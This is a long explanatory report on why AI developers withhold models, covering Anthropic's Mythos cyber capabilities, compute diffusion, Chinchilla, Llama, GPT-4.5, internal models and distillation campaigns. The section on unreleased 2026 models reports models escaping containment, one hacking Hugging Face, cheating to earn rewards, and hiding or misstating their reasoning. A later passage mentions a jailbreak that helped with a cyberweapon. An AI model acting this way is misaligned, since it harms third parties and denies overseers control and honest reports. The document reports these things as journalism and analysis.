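OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman runs a direct competitor, but others had similar suspicions. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, notes that Anthropic's valuation rose after the warnings and that the company released a version of the model two months later anyway. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* is also sympathetic to this view, though it calls Fable very impressive. Nolan notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before it released Fable 5.

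Anthropic clearly benefited from the attention, but outside researchers have been able to check some of its claims about the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model develops exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

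Some people had argued that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI attributes this partly to tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the benchmarks were also too easy to separate the two models, since both scored near the maximum.

There is less evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding vulnerabilities. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations had also started spending much more to look for flaws, partly because of Anthropic's credits. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

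One test of this was on curl, a widely used data-transfer tool that its maintainers had already checked with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The security startup AISLE claimed that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large project, but the result suggests that finding vulnerabilities was not a new ability.

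This fits the reason Anthropic emphasised. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. The independent evidence is also strongest for this ability. Willison thought the caution was justified in this case, though he acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to build buzz.

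Marcus also argued that the panic was misplaced because nothing terrible had happened in the two months after the announcement. But Anthropic gave only vetted partners access during that time, so those months did not show what would have happened if everyone could have used Mythos Preview without safeguards.

### How much time withholding buys

Anthropic could keep its model private, but it could not stop other developers from training a similar one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) offers a simple way to think about how quickly other developers catch up.

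Suppose a developer spends i dollars on computing power to train a model. The function f_h describes how many operations that money buys, which depends on the price and speed of the hardware. The function f_a describes how good a model the developer can train with those operations, which depends on the quality of its algorithms. The performance of the model, p, is then:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The two functions combine into one, f_c, called compute efficiency, so p = f_c(i). Hardware and algorithms both improve over time, so the same amount of money buys better performance each year.

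This has two consequences. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it. For example, training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that developers who keep spending the same amount get better models. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover dangerous abilities first, and by the time smaller developers reach the same abilities, the leaders have usually moved further ahead.

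The image example implies that costs fell about 3.8-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would reach the same performance about 21 months later, while a rival with the same budget and equally good algorithms would have no delay. Language models may follow a different rate, but the length of the head start would still depend heavily on the rival's budget and algorithms.

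The gap can also be longer or shorter than this model implies. Leading developers lengthen it by continually increasing their spending and often keeping their best algorithms secret. Smaller developers can shorten it if they steal a model's weights or if a leading developer publishes them. Withholding a model blocks the easiest ways to get its abilities, but it doesn't stop training from getting cheaper.

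Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders use their head start for defence, for example by finding vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Project Glasswing closely follows this strategy.

Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. In May, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had guessed that other leading labs were 1 to 3 months behind and Chinese models perhaps 6 to 12 months behind. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question*, reports these guesses and notes that GPT-5.5 had already done almost as well as Mythos in UK government tests of a complete cyberattack.

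Closed models seem to have caught up within the predicted time. On CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-step attacks, Mythos Preview scored 29.2%. Anthropic now reports 67.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. The comparison is rough because each company's models faced different tasks, and the test may have changed since June. Still, the differences are large enough to suggest Mythos Preview is no longer exceptional.

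Open-weight models are a greater concern for misuse because users can remove their safeguards, but estimates of how far behind they are remain rough. In April, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put America's lead over China at three to six months, according to The Edge Singapore. That is about half of Amodei's estimate. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, but both figures are opinions about Chinese models in general, not measurements of how well open-weight models can hack.

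Epoch AI's index gives a slightly better estimate. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April, leading models would normally have reached its level around November 2026. If open-weight models are three to six months behind that trend, they would reach it between February and May 2027. These dates are within Anthropic's predicted range, but the uncertainty in the index alone could move them by several months in either direction. The delay also depends on the skill. If AISLE is right, open-weight models could already recognise some of the same vulnerabilities in spring 2026, so the head start mainly applied to exploits.

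This is probably not enough time to fix everything. Anthropic estimated that its open-source scan had already found nearly 3,900 real and serious vulnerabilities. Maintainers had patched 75 in the six and a half weeks after the project's launch, or about 12 a week. At that rate, the rest would take more than six years. Patching would probably speed up, since most maintainers still had weeks left to respond. But even at ten times the early rate, the rest would take nearly eight months, which is most of the head start.

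## Chinchilla, Llama and the research models of 2026: developers that did not sell access

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public mainly because people could misuse it. Other developers have had more ordinary reasons not to sell access to a model, such as building it only for research or making their money in other ways. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also had models far stronger than any they sold, and many of their employees doubted that the companies could release them safely.

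### Chinchilla: a model built to test a prediction

In March 2022 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, described Chinchilla, a language model that outperformed models several times its size. DeepMind published its method and results but offered neither an API nor the weights. In the model card, a short summary of what a model is for, DeepMind listed its own researchers as the intended users and wrote, "We will not make this model available publicly."

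The card doesn't explain the decision. It warns that the model can produce toxic text and shouldn't be used in applications without further safety work, so fear of harm may have contributed. But DeepMind built Chinchilla to answer a research question, which didn't require customers.

The question was how to spend a fixed training budget. A developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more text. If N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text, the number of operations needed, C, is roughly:

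C = 6ND

On a fixed budget, doubling the size of a model halves the amount of text the developer can train it on. The standard advice, from research published in 2020, was to spend most of any extra money on a larger model. A developer with ten times the budget was supposed to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked this advice by training more than 400 smaller models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They analysed the results in three ways, one of which was to fit them to this formula:

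L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. The researchers estimated A, B, α and β from their experiments. With a fixed budget, a developer can shrink the second or third term only by letting the other grow, so the best choice is the model size and amount of text that give the lowest total.

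All three methods led to a similar conclusion, that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. A developer with ten times as much computation available should therefore roughly triple both. By this standard, the largest models of the time were much too big for the amount of text used to train them.

One of them was DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. The researchers calculated that a model with 40 to 70 billion would have made better use of the same computing power. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as much text as they had used for Gopher. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. DeepMind could afford only one such comparison at full scale, but Chinchilla also beat Gopher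 on nearly every other test.

DeepMind therefore got a better model with about the same training compute. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, so the company's researchers could also run and fine-tune it on less hardware. The results could help companies avoid spending heavily on models too large for their budgets. The researchers estimated, for example, that a trillion-parameter model made sense only for a developer with about 220 times Gopher's training compute.

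DeepMind's competitors couldn't use Chinchilla, but they could train a similar model, and the paper showed them how large to make it and how much text to use. An API would have let outsiders use Chinchilla without showing them how to build such a model, so the paper may have done more to spread the technology than an API would.

The Chinchilla result, often summarised as a rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, is less useful to a company that sells a lot of access. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget that excludes the cost of inference.

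Running a model can eventually take more computing power than training it did. Running takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes, so Chinchilla would have used as much computing power for inference as for training once it had processed 4.2 trillion tokens. A research model may never process that many, but a popular product can process more. Companies with many users therefore often train a smaller model on far more text than the rule recommends, because the smaller model is cheaper to serve.

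### Llama: free weights and no API

Meta gave outsiders much more access than DeepMind did. It began publishing the weights of its Llama models in 2023, but for about two years it didn't offer its own API for them. Customers who wanted an API used third-party hosts.

Most leading AI companies keep their weights private, partly because rivals could copy or fine-tune a published model and undercut its developer. Meta had less to lose because it makes most of its money from advertising. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company's business did not rely on selling access to AI models, so releasing Llama did not "undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research" (Fortune, 2025).

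This explains why Meta could afford to give Llama away. It probably wanted to do so partly to gain influence over the tools that other developers use. In *Everything we announced at our first-ever LlamaCon* (2025), Meta reported more than a billion downloads and described Llama as a leader among open models. Third-party hosts also made Llama available to people who couldn't run it themselves, so Meta did not have to pay for the servers.

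Meta announced its own Llama API on 29 April 2025, but it was a free preview for a limited number of applicants. Customers could fine-tune a small Llama model on Meta's servers and take the result to any other host. Meta also made the API compatible with OpenAI's software, so developers could easily switch existing products to Llama. At this stage, the API looked more like a way to attract developers than a business.

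A year later Meta no longer published the weights of its newest model, Muse Spark. The model launched on 8 April 2026 and ran Meta's own AI assistant, but Meta offered API access only to selected partners in a "private preview". Fortune pointed out that this made Muse Spark more closed than rivals' paid models, which any customer could buy. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) concentrates on what the model would do for users of Meta's own apps. Meta could reach billions of users without selling developers access to the model.

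Meta began selling access to Muse Spark in July. In *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API*, De Paola, Treacy and Walters (2026) write that developers had been asking since April for a way to build with the model. The updated version, Muse Spark 1.1, cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, and was at first available only to developers in the United States. According to Quartz (2026), this was the first time Meta had charged businesses for access to one of its AI models.

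Zuckerberg said the price was about a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for comparable models, but the fraction depends on which models are compared. At eight input tokens per output token, the ratio used earlier for Mistral Large 4, Muse Spark 1.1 costs about $1.58 per million tokens, which is 22% of the price of Claude Opus 5 and 37% of the price of Claude Sonnet 5.

Quartz connects the change to pressure from investors, who wanted returns on Meta's growing spending on AI infrastructure. If that is right, Meta was uninterested in selling access only while advertising could cover its AI spending without investors objecting. A developer that skips an API because it doesn't need the revenue can change its mind quickly, since it has no safety problem to solve first.

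Meta has not settled on one approach since then. In August it announced a plan to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, as part of a campaign to make American open models the best in the world, Fortune reported. In October it launched two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Kanchwala (2026), in *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*, reports that Meta sells Muse Wonder through its API but limits Muse Wonder Full to subscribers of Muse Code, its coding product. Subscribers can use the model only inside Meta's software, so other companies can't build products on it.

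### GPT-4.5: an API that cost too much to keep

OpenAI sells access to its models, but in 2025 it withdrew one, GPT-4.5, largely because of what it cost to run. It had released the model on 27 February 2025 as a preview in ChatGPT and its API. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called the model "very large and compute-intensive" and told developers that OpenAI might not keep it in the API, because the company had to balance serving existing models against building new ones.

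OpenAI seemed unsure about the model in other ways. According to Fortune, the company at first wrote in its technical paper that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of AI, then deleted that line within hours.

On 14 April, less than seven weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API on 14 July. It recommended GPT-4.1, which it released the same day. The table uses the prices and test results that OpenAI published for the two models.

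| | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens | $75 | $2 |
| Price per million output tokens | $150 | $8 |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.0% | 54.6% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 36.7% | 48.1% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 69.5% | 66.3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 90.8% | 90.2% |
| Following difficult instructions (OpenAI's own test) | 54.0% | 49.1% |

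GPT-4.1 was much better than GPT-4.5 at coding and mathematics and slightly worse at some other tasks. With typical discounts for cached input, OpenAI estimated that GPT-4.5 cost an average of $68 per million tokens, 37 times as much as GPT-4.1 at $1.84. In *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, OpenAI justified withdrawing GPT-4.5 by pointing to GPT-4.1's similar or better performance on many tasks at much lower cost. In a statement included in a TechCrunch article that Ammon News reprinted, OpenAI added that it wanted "to prioritize building future models".

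OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API even though it could charge customers $150 per million tokens. It has not published what the model cost to run, so the API may have been profitable. But around the time of the launch, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was "out of GPUs", according to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. A GPU answering GPT-4.5 requests can't train the next model or serve customers of a cheaper one. This lost capacity was probably the main drawback of serving GPT-4.5, and OpenAI could not remove it just by raising the price.

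GPT-4.5 stayed in ChatGPT for paying customers, so OpenAI evidently didn't consider it too dangerous to use. Some developers regretted losing the API. One replied to OpenAI's shutdown notice (2025) on its developer forum that GPT-4.1 was still far behind GPT-4.5 in their own tests, while another wrote that they had already been reluctant to use GPT-4.5 because of the price. If OpenAI had published the weights, a third-party host might have sold access to the model, but it hadn't, so these developers had nowhere else to get it.

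### The unreleased models of 2026

In *AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios article published on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had internal models far more powerful than the ones they sold. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

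Unreleased models had also caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents. In one, a model hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. In internal tests, researchers had found these models difficult or impossible to contain or control.

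Two problems came up in particular. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward. Researchers have relied on a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. Some employees thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several also feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

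The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show what most employees at either company think. Worried employees may also be more likely to talk to a journalist. But some people have made similar statements under their own names. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment, who works on making models behave as intended, wrote that AI development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

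In response to the concerns, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the hardest safety work was still ahead and that the company might slow down or hold back, even to its own disadvantage.

### Why keep a model internal?

Mills's sources gave unsolved problems of control as the reason, and those problems explain why some employees want to stop training models as well as releasing them. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview over a different concern. Vetting customers can keep a model away from people who would misuse it, but it doesn't help much if the model might cause harm while a trustworthy customer is using it.

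The companies also have a strong reason to use these models internally. DeepMind benefited from what its researchers learned by building Chinchilla, but the newer models can do research themselves, and Mills lists AI research among the fields in which they have advanced rapidly. A model that helps its developer build a better successor may be worth its training cost even if nobody buys access to it. Withholding access also keeps competitors from getting the same help.

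Internal use is a convenient answer to the safety concerns, because the company gives up some sales but keeps the research benefits. The concerns may still be sincere. The company would give up much more if it stopped training or using the model, so doing that would be better evidence that safety came first.

Secrecy is another possible motive. Withholding an API stops competitors from studying a model's answers or using them for distillation. There is little sign that the companies wanted to hide how good their models were, since both used them for mathematical results that became public. They may still have wanted to keep competitors from copying the models' outputs, although neither company's reply to Axios mentions this.

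The cost of serving the unreleased models isn't public. GPT-4.5 shows that cost can be enough to end an API, and Anthropic's leaked draft about Mythos described that model as very expensive to serve. The strongest models in late 2026 could be very expensive to serve too. But a chip shortage would lead a company to charge high prices, limit use or wait for a more efficient version, and it wouldn't make employees argue that the company should never release the model.

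A control problem is therefore the explanation with the strongest evidence, at least for what the employees want. The evidence that it explains what the companies have decided is weaker, because neither company told Axios that it would keep its models internal permanently. Mills also describes a compromise that some people favour, in which the companies keep their most capable models in-house and give customers access through products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics. Customers would get some of the benefits but couldn't send the model any request they liked.

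### Is internal use safer?

Internal use reduces some risks. Outsiders can't ask the model to help with a cyberattack, and competitors can't collect its answers. The developer knows everyone who uses it and can turn it off without breaking customers' products. Keeping a model internal prevents most misuse by strangers unless someone steals the weights, but misuse by strangers isn't the only danger.

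A model kept internal can still behave badly. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that the company's responsibility begins during training and includes how it uses its own models. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview in February addressed a similar concern.

The Hugging Face incident supports Anthropic's point, because the model responsible harmed another company even though it had not been released to the public. Developers give internal models access to computers so the models can do useful work, and a model that gets past the limits on that access can affect people who never agreed to use it.

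Internal models may also have fewer safeguards than the ones on sale. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), developers normally train public models to refuse harmful requests, and they add filters and usage limits. Their own staff may use "helpful-only" versions designed to comply with any request. These versions may also be able to run code, start training runs and change experimental software. A mistake by a model with these abilities could affect the developer's next model as well as its current systems.

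Outsiders have less chance to notice such a mistake. When a company sells access to a model, customers and independent researchers can test it and report problems. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues write in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that models used only inside a company are the ones the research community understands least. They acknowledge that having little information about how companies use AI internally limits their own work too.

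Most legal duties begin when a developer releases a system to the public, and companies have to disclose very little about internal use, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. A company that withholds a model because it is too dangerous may therefore face fewer obligations than if it had put the model on sale. Stix and colleagues think regulators could in theory interpret some existing rules to cover internal use, but note that other experts see internal use as a potential loophole.

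Developers have to take some precautions before deciding whether to release a model. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a recent model to improve security. Delaying pretraining reduces the risk to the company's own systems and the risk of theft, neither of which depends on whether the finished model has an API.

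## Distillation: how rivals copy a model through its API

A developer that sells API access can keep its model's weights private, but a rival can still train its own model on the answers the API returns, which is called distillation. This can give the rival some of the original model's abilities for much less than it would cost to develop them from scratch.

### How it works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. A rival writes many prompts, often about one skill such as fixing software bugs, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It then throws out the bad answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest.

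For each saved answer, the training process tries to reduce this quantity:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to that token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The sum runs over the whole answer. L is low when the student would have been likely to write the same answer, so reducing L over many examples makes the student respond more like the teacher, including to prompts outside those examples.

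An API customer usually sees only the tokens the teacher outputs. Someone with the teacher's weights could learn more from each prompt, because they could also see the probability of every possible next token.

A rival may need few answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model, producing 10,750 examples in two languages. They then used these examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

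### What the student gains

DeepSeek measured the effect of distillation on its own models in its January 2025 paper on R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. It fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, and R1 wrote most of them. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same original model by trial and error, without R1's answers, it scored 47.0%.

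The student therefore made up most of the difference on mathematics. It made up less than half on graduate-level science questions, where it scored 62.1%, compared with 71.5% for R1 and 55.0% for the model without a teacher. This may be because these questions depend more on knowledge, which a small model has less room to store.

DeepSeek could train the students on R1's full written reasoning, an advantage that a rival using an API may lack. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether distillation can help a developer overtake its teacher. According to AsiaOne, distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

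The teacher's safeguards probably won't transfer to the student. A rival has little reason to keep refusals in its training data, and the filters around an API are separate software that distillation doesn't copy. The rival would have to add safeguards of its own.

### Anthropic's accusations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the number of exchanges (prompts and their answers) for each company.

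| Company | Exchanges | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive queries to avoid censorship problems |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Working as an agent, coding, data analysis, using a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, using and coordinating software tools |

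DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges. That could still be enough to matter, since the Shanghai project used far fewer examples. In some requests, DeepSeek instead asked Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria. A developer can use such grades to reward a student model for its better attempts.

MiniMax was still collecting Claude's answers when Anthropic discovered its campaign. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

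The cost would have been small by the standards of AI development. At Claude Opus 5's list price, an exchange with 1,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs 5.5 cents, so 16 million would cost about $880,000. The actual cost may have been higher if the exchanges were much longer, or lower if the companies used cheaper models.

Anthropic said it was highly confident about who was responsible, partly because technical data about the requests matched particular researchers and other companies had seen the same activity. But Anthropic competes with the three companies, and it did not measure how much the answers improved their models.

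The accusations grew over the following months. In a letter to the Senate Banking Committee dated 10 June, Anthropic said operators linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for about 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. If both counts used the same method, at least 122 million of these came after 5 June, so the letter had not stopped them. By then Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies in all, including Xiaomi and, according to CyberScoop, Zhipu.

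Few of the accused companies have replied publicly. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the September figures, and it had not answered the state-run *Global Times* when that paper covered the June letter. DeepSeek responded to an earlier version of the charge in 2025. Its researchers told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which may have contained AI-generated text.

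### OpenAI's memo and the US government

OpenAI had made similar accusations eleven days before Anthropic's February post, in a memo to the House committee on competition with China. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs", according to the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models for distillation, The News reported. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about the memo. In written testimony to the same committee in April, Mahmood noted that Google and xAI had made such accusations too.

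On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He warned that distilled products could appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, the security association ASIS reported. The State Department then sent a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

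The government published much more detail in September in an advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They think the Chinese government probably knew.

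The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. That criticism is fair if "cost" means what American companies spent to develop the teacher models, but less convincing if it means what DeepSeek itself spent. At the price assumed above, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted would have cost about $8,000, though DeepSeek may have collected far more from other companies.

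The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. This can't be right as written, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, long after R1 first came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or got the dates wrong.

The larger disagreement is about how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation. The agencies call it the "critical core" of the six companies' development, and a US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much distillation contributed.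 A good test would be to train the same model with and without the American models' answers, as DeepSeek did with answers from R1, but only the Chinese companies could run this test on their own models.

### What the defences cost honest customers

Usage quotas are the oldest defence. Shevlane reported that OpenAI designed the GPT-3 API partly to stop users from copying the model, and that customers had to apply for a higher quota. Quotas work less well against a rival with many accounts. The 25,000 accounts in Anthropic's June letter averaged about 26 exchanges a day each, fewer than a programmer might need in a morning. At the peak of the activity described in the September report, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, an average of at most about 860 each. A quota might block that, but it could also block a company running automated agents.

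Developers can also hide the model's reasoning. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the full reasoning and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Customers still pay for the hidden tokens, and they have less information for working out why an answer is wrong. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully prevent copying either. Anthropic found DeepSeek asking Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produces new training text even if the original reasoning stays hidden.

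Identity checks burden small customers more than large ones. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because people setting up fraudulent accounts had exploited these routes most often. An established company can easily produce business records, but a student or a two-person startup may not have them.

Monitoring also affects privacy, because the provider has to store requests and compare them across customers. A single request for help with data analysis looks harmless, but Anthropic says it recognises distillation when tens of thousands of similar requests arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

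The agencies' advice to "subtly alter" answers to suspected distillers may be the most worrying proposal for honest users. Those wrongly flagged may rely on a slightly worse answer, whereas after a refusal they would know to look elsewhere. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of which belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. The detector would flag 22,500 distillers and nearly 50,000 honest customers. Anthropic said in February that it was developing ways to make outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. In June, after researchers objected, it dropped invisible restrictions on people building rival models, so the agencies were recommending something close to what Anthropic had already abandoned.

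Excluding customers by region or ownership is simpler, but it affects people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, for what it calls national security reasons. A Chinese-owned retailer in Singapore can't buy it, even if it only wants help with customer emails. The rule may have made distillation slower and more expensive, but it didn't prevent it. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba still got answers to 151 million prompts.

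A developer can go further and delay the API or refuse to offer one. In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects that, as a result, governments and approved companies will get new models first, while most startups and foreign customers will get only limited products such as chatbots and coding tools. Customers couldn't build their own services on these products, and rivals would find it harder to collect answers in bulk.

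Leicht argues that developers might accept these drawbacks for financial reasons. If a rival can distil a new model within six months, the original developer has only those six months to earn back its research spending. Leicht also reports that many employees at leading AI companies think better monitoring and usage rules could solve the problem. If they are right, developers could avoid the harsher restrictions.

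### Is it just ordinary practice?

China's commerce ministry rejected the September advisory, calling distillation a neutral technique that developers worldwide use, including American ones, and accusing Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry threatened to retaliate if the United States acted against Chinese companies on these grounds. Chinese officials had been somewhat more flexible in private talks in July, saying they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no firm commitments, a US official told Reuters.

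Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called Anthropic's accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". The idea is that companies that already lead lose little by forbidding the cheapest way to catch up. The article appeared in Chinese state media, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, adds that American developers build products on Chinese models. They generally have permission, though, because the Chinese companies chose to publish the weights.

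Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate in itself and notes that AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. It objects to competitors using fake accounts, breaking its terms and getting around its regional restrictions. It also argues that distilled models would spread dangerous abilities without the safeguards, including to foreign militaries and intelligence services.

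The complaint about fake accounts is strong, but it doesn't justify forbidding distillation by a competitor that uses its real name and pays full price. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict this, with some exceptions, and the restrictions apply to American startups as well as Chinese companies. The safety argument covers only part of the ban, since a startup that distils Claude's skill at summarising contracts isn't spreading a dangerous ability. For cases like that, the best defence is Leicht's point about recovering the cost of research. That may be a good reason for a ban, but the ban would recover the cost by protecting the companies that already have the best models, and critics say this protection is its real purpose.

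## The June 2026 export order: access withdrawn by a government

In the cases so far, the developer decided who could use its model. But in June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer in the world because of a letter from the US Commerce Department, three days after releasing them.

### The order of 12 June

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, whether in the United States or abroad, including foreign nationals on its own staff. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

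Under the order, Americans could go on using both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so that figure probably counts people who could have used it rather than people who did.

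The letter didn't explain the security concern. Most of the government's public explanation came from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, whose account appears in Rozenshtein (2026), *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. According to Sacks, a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak (a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards) that could help make a cyberweapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

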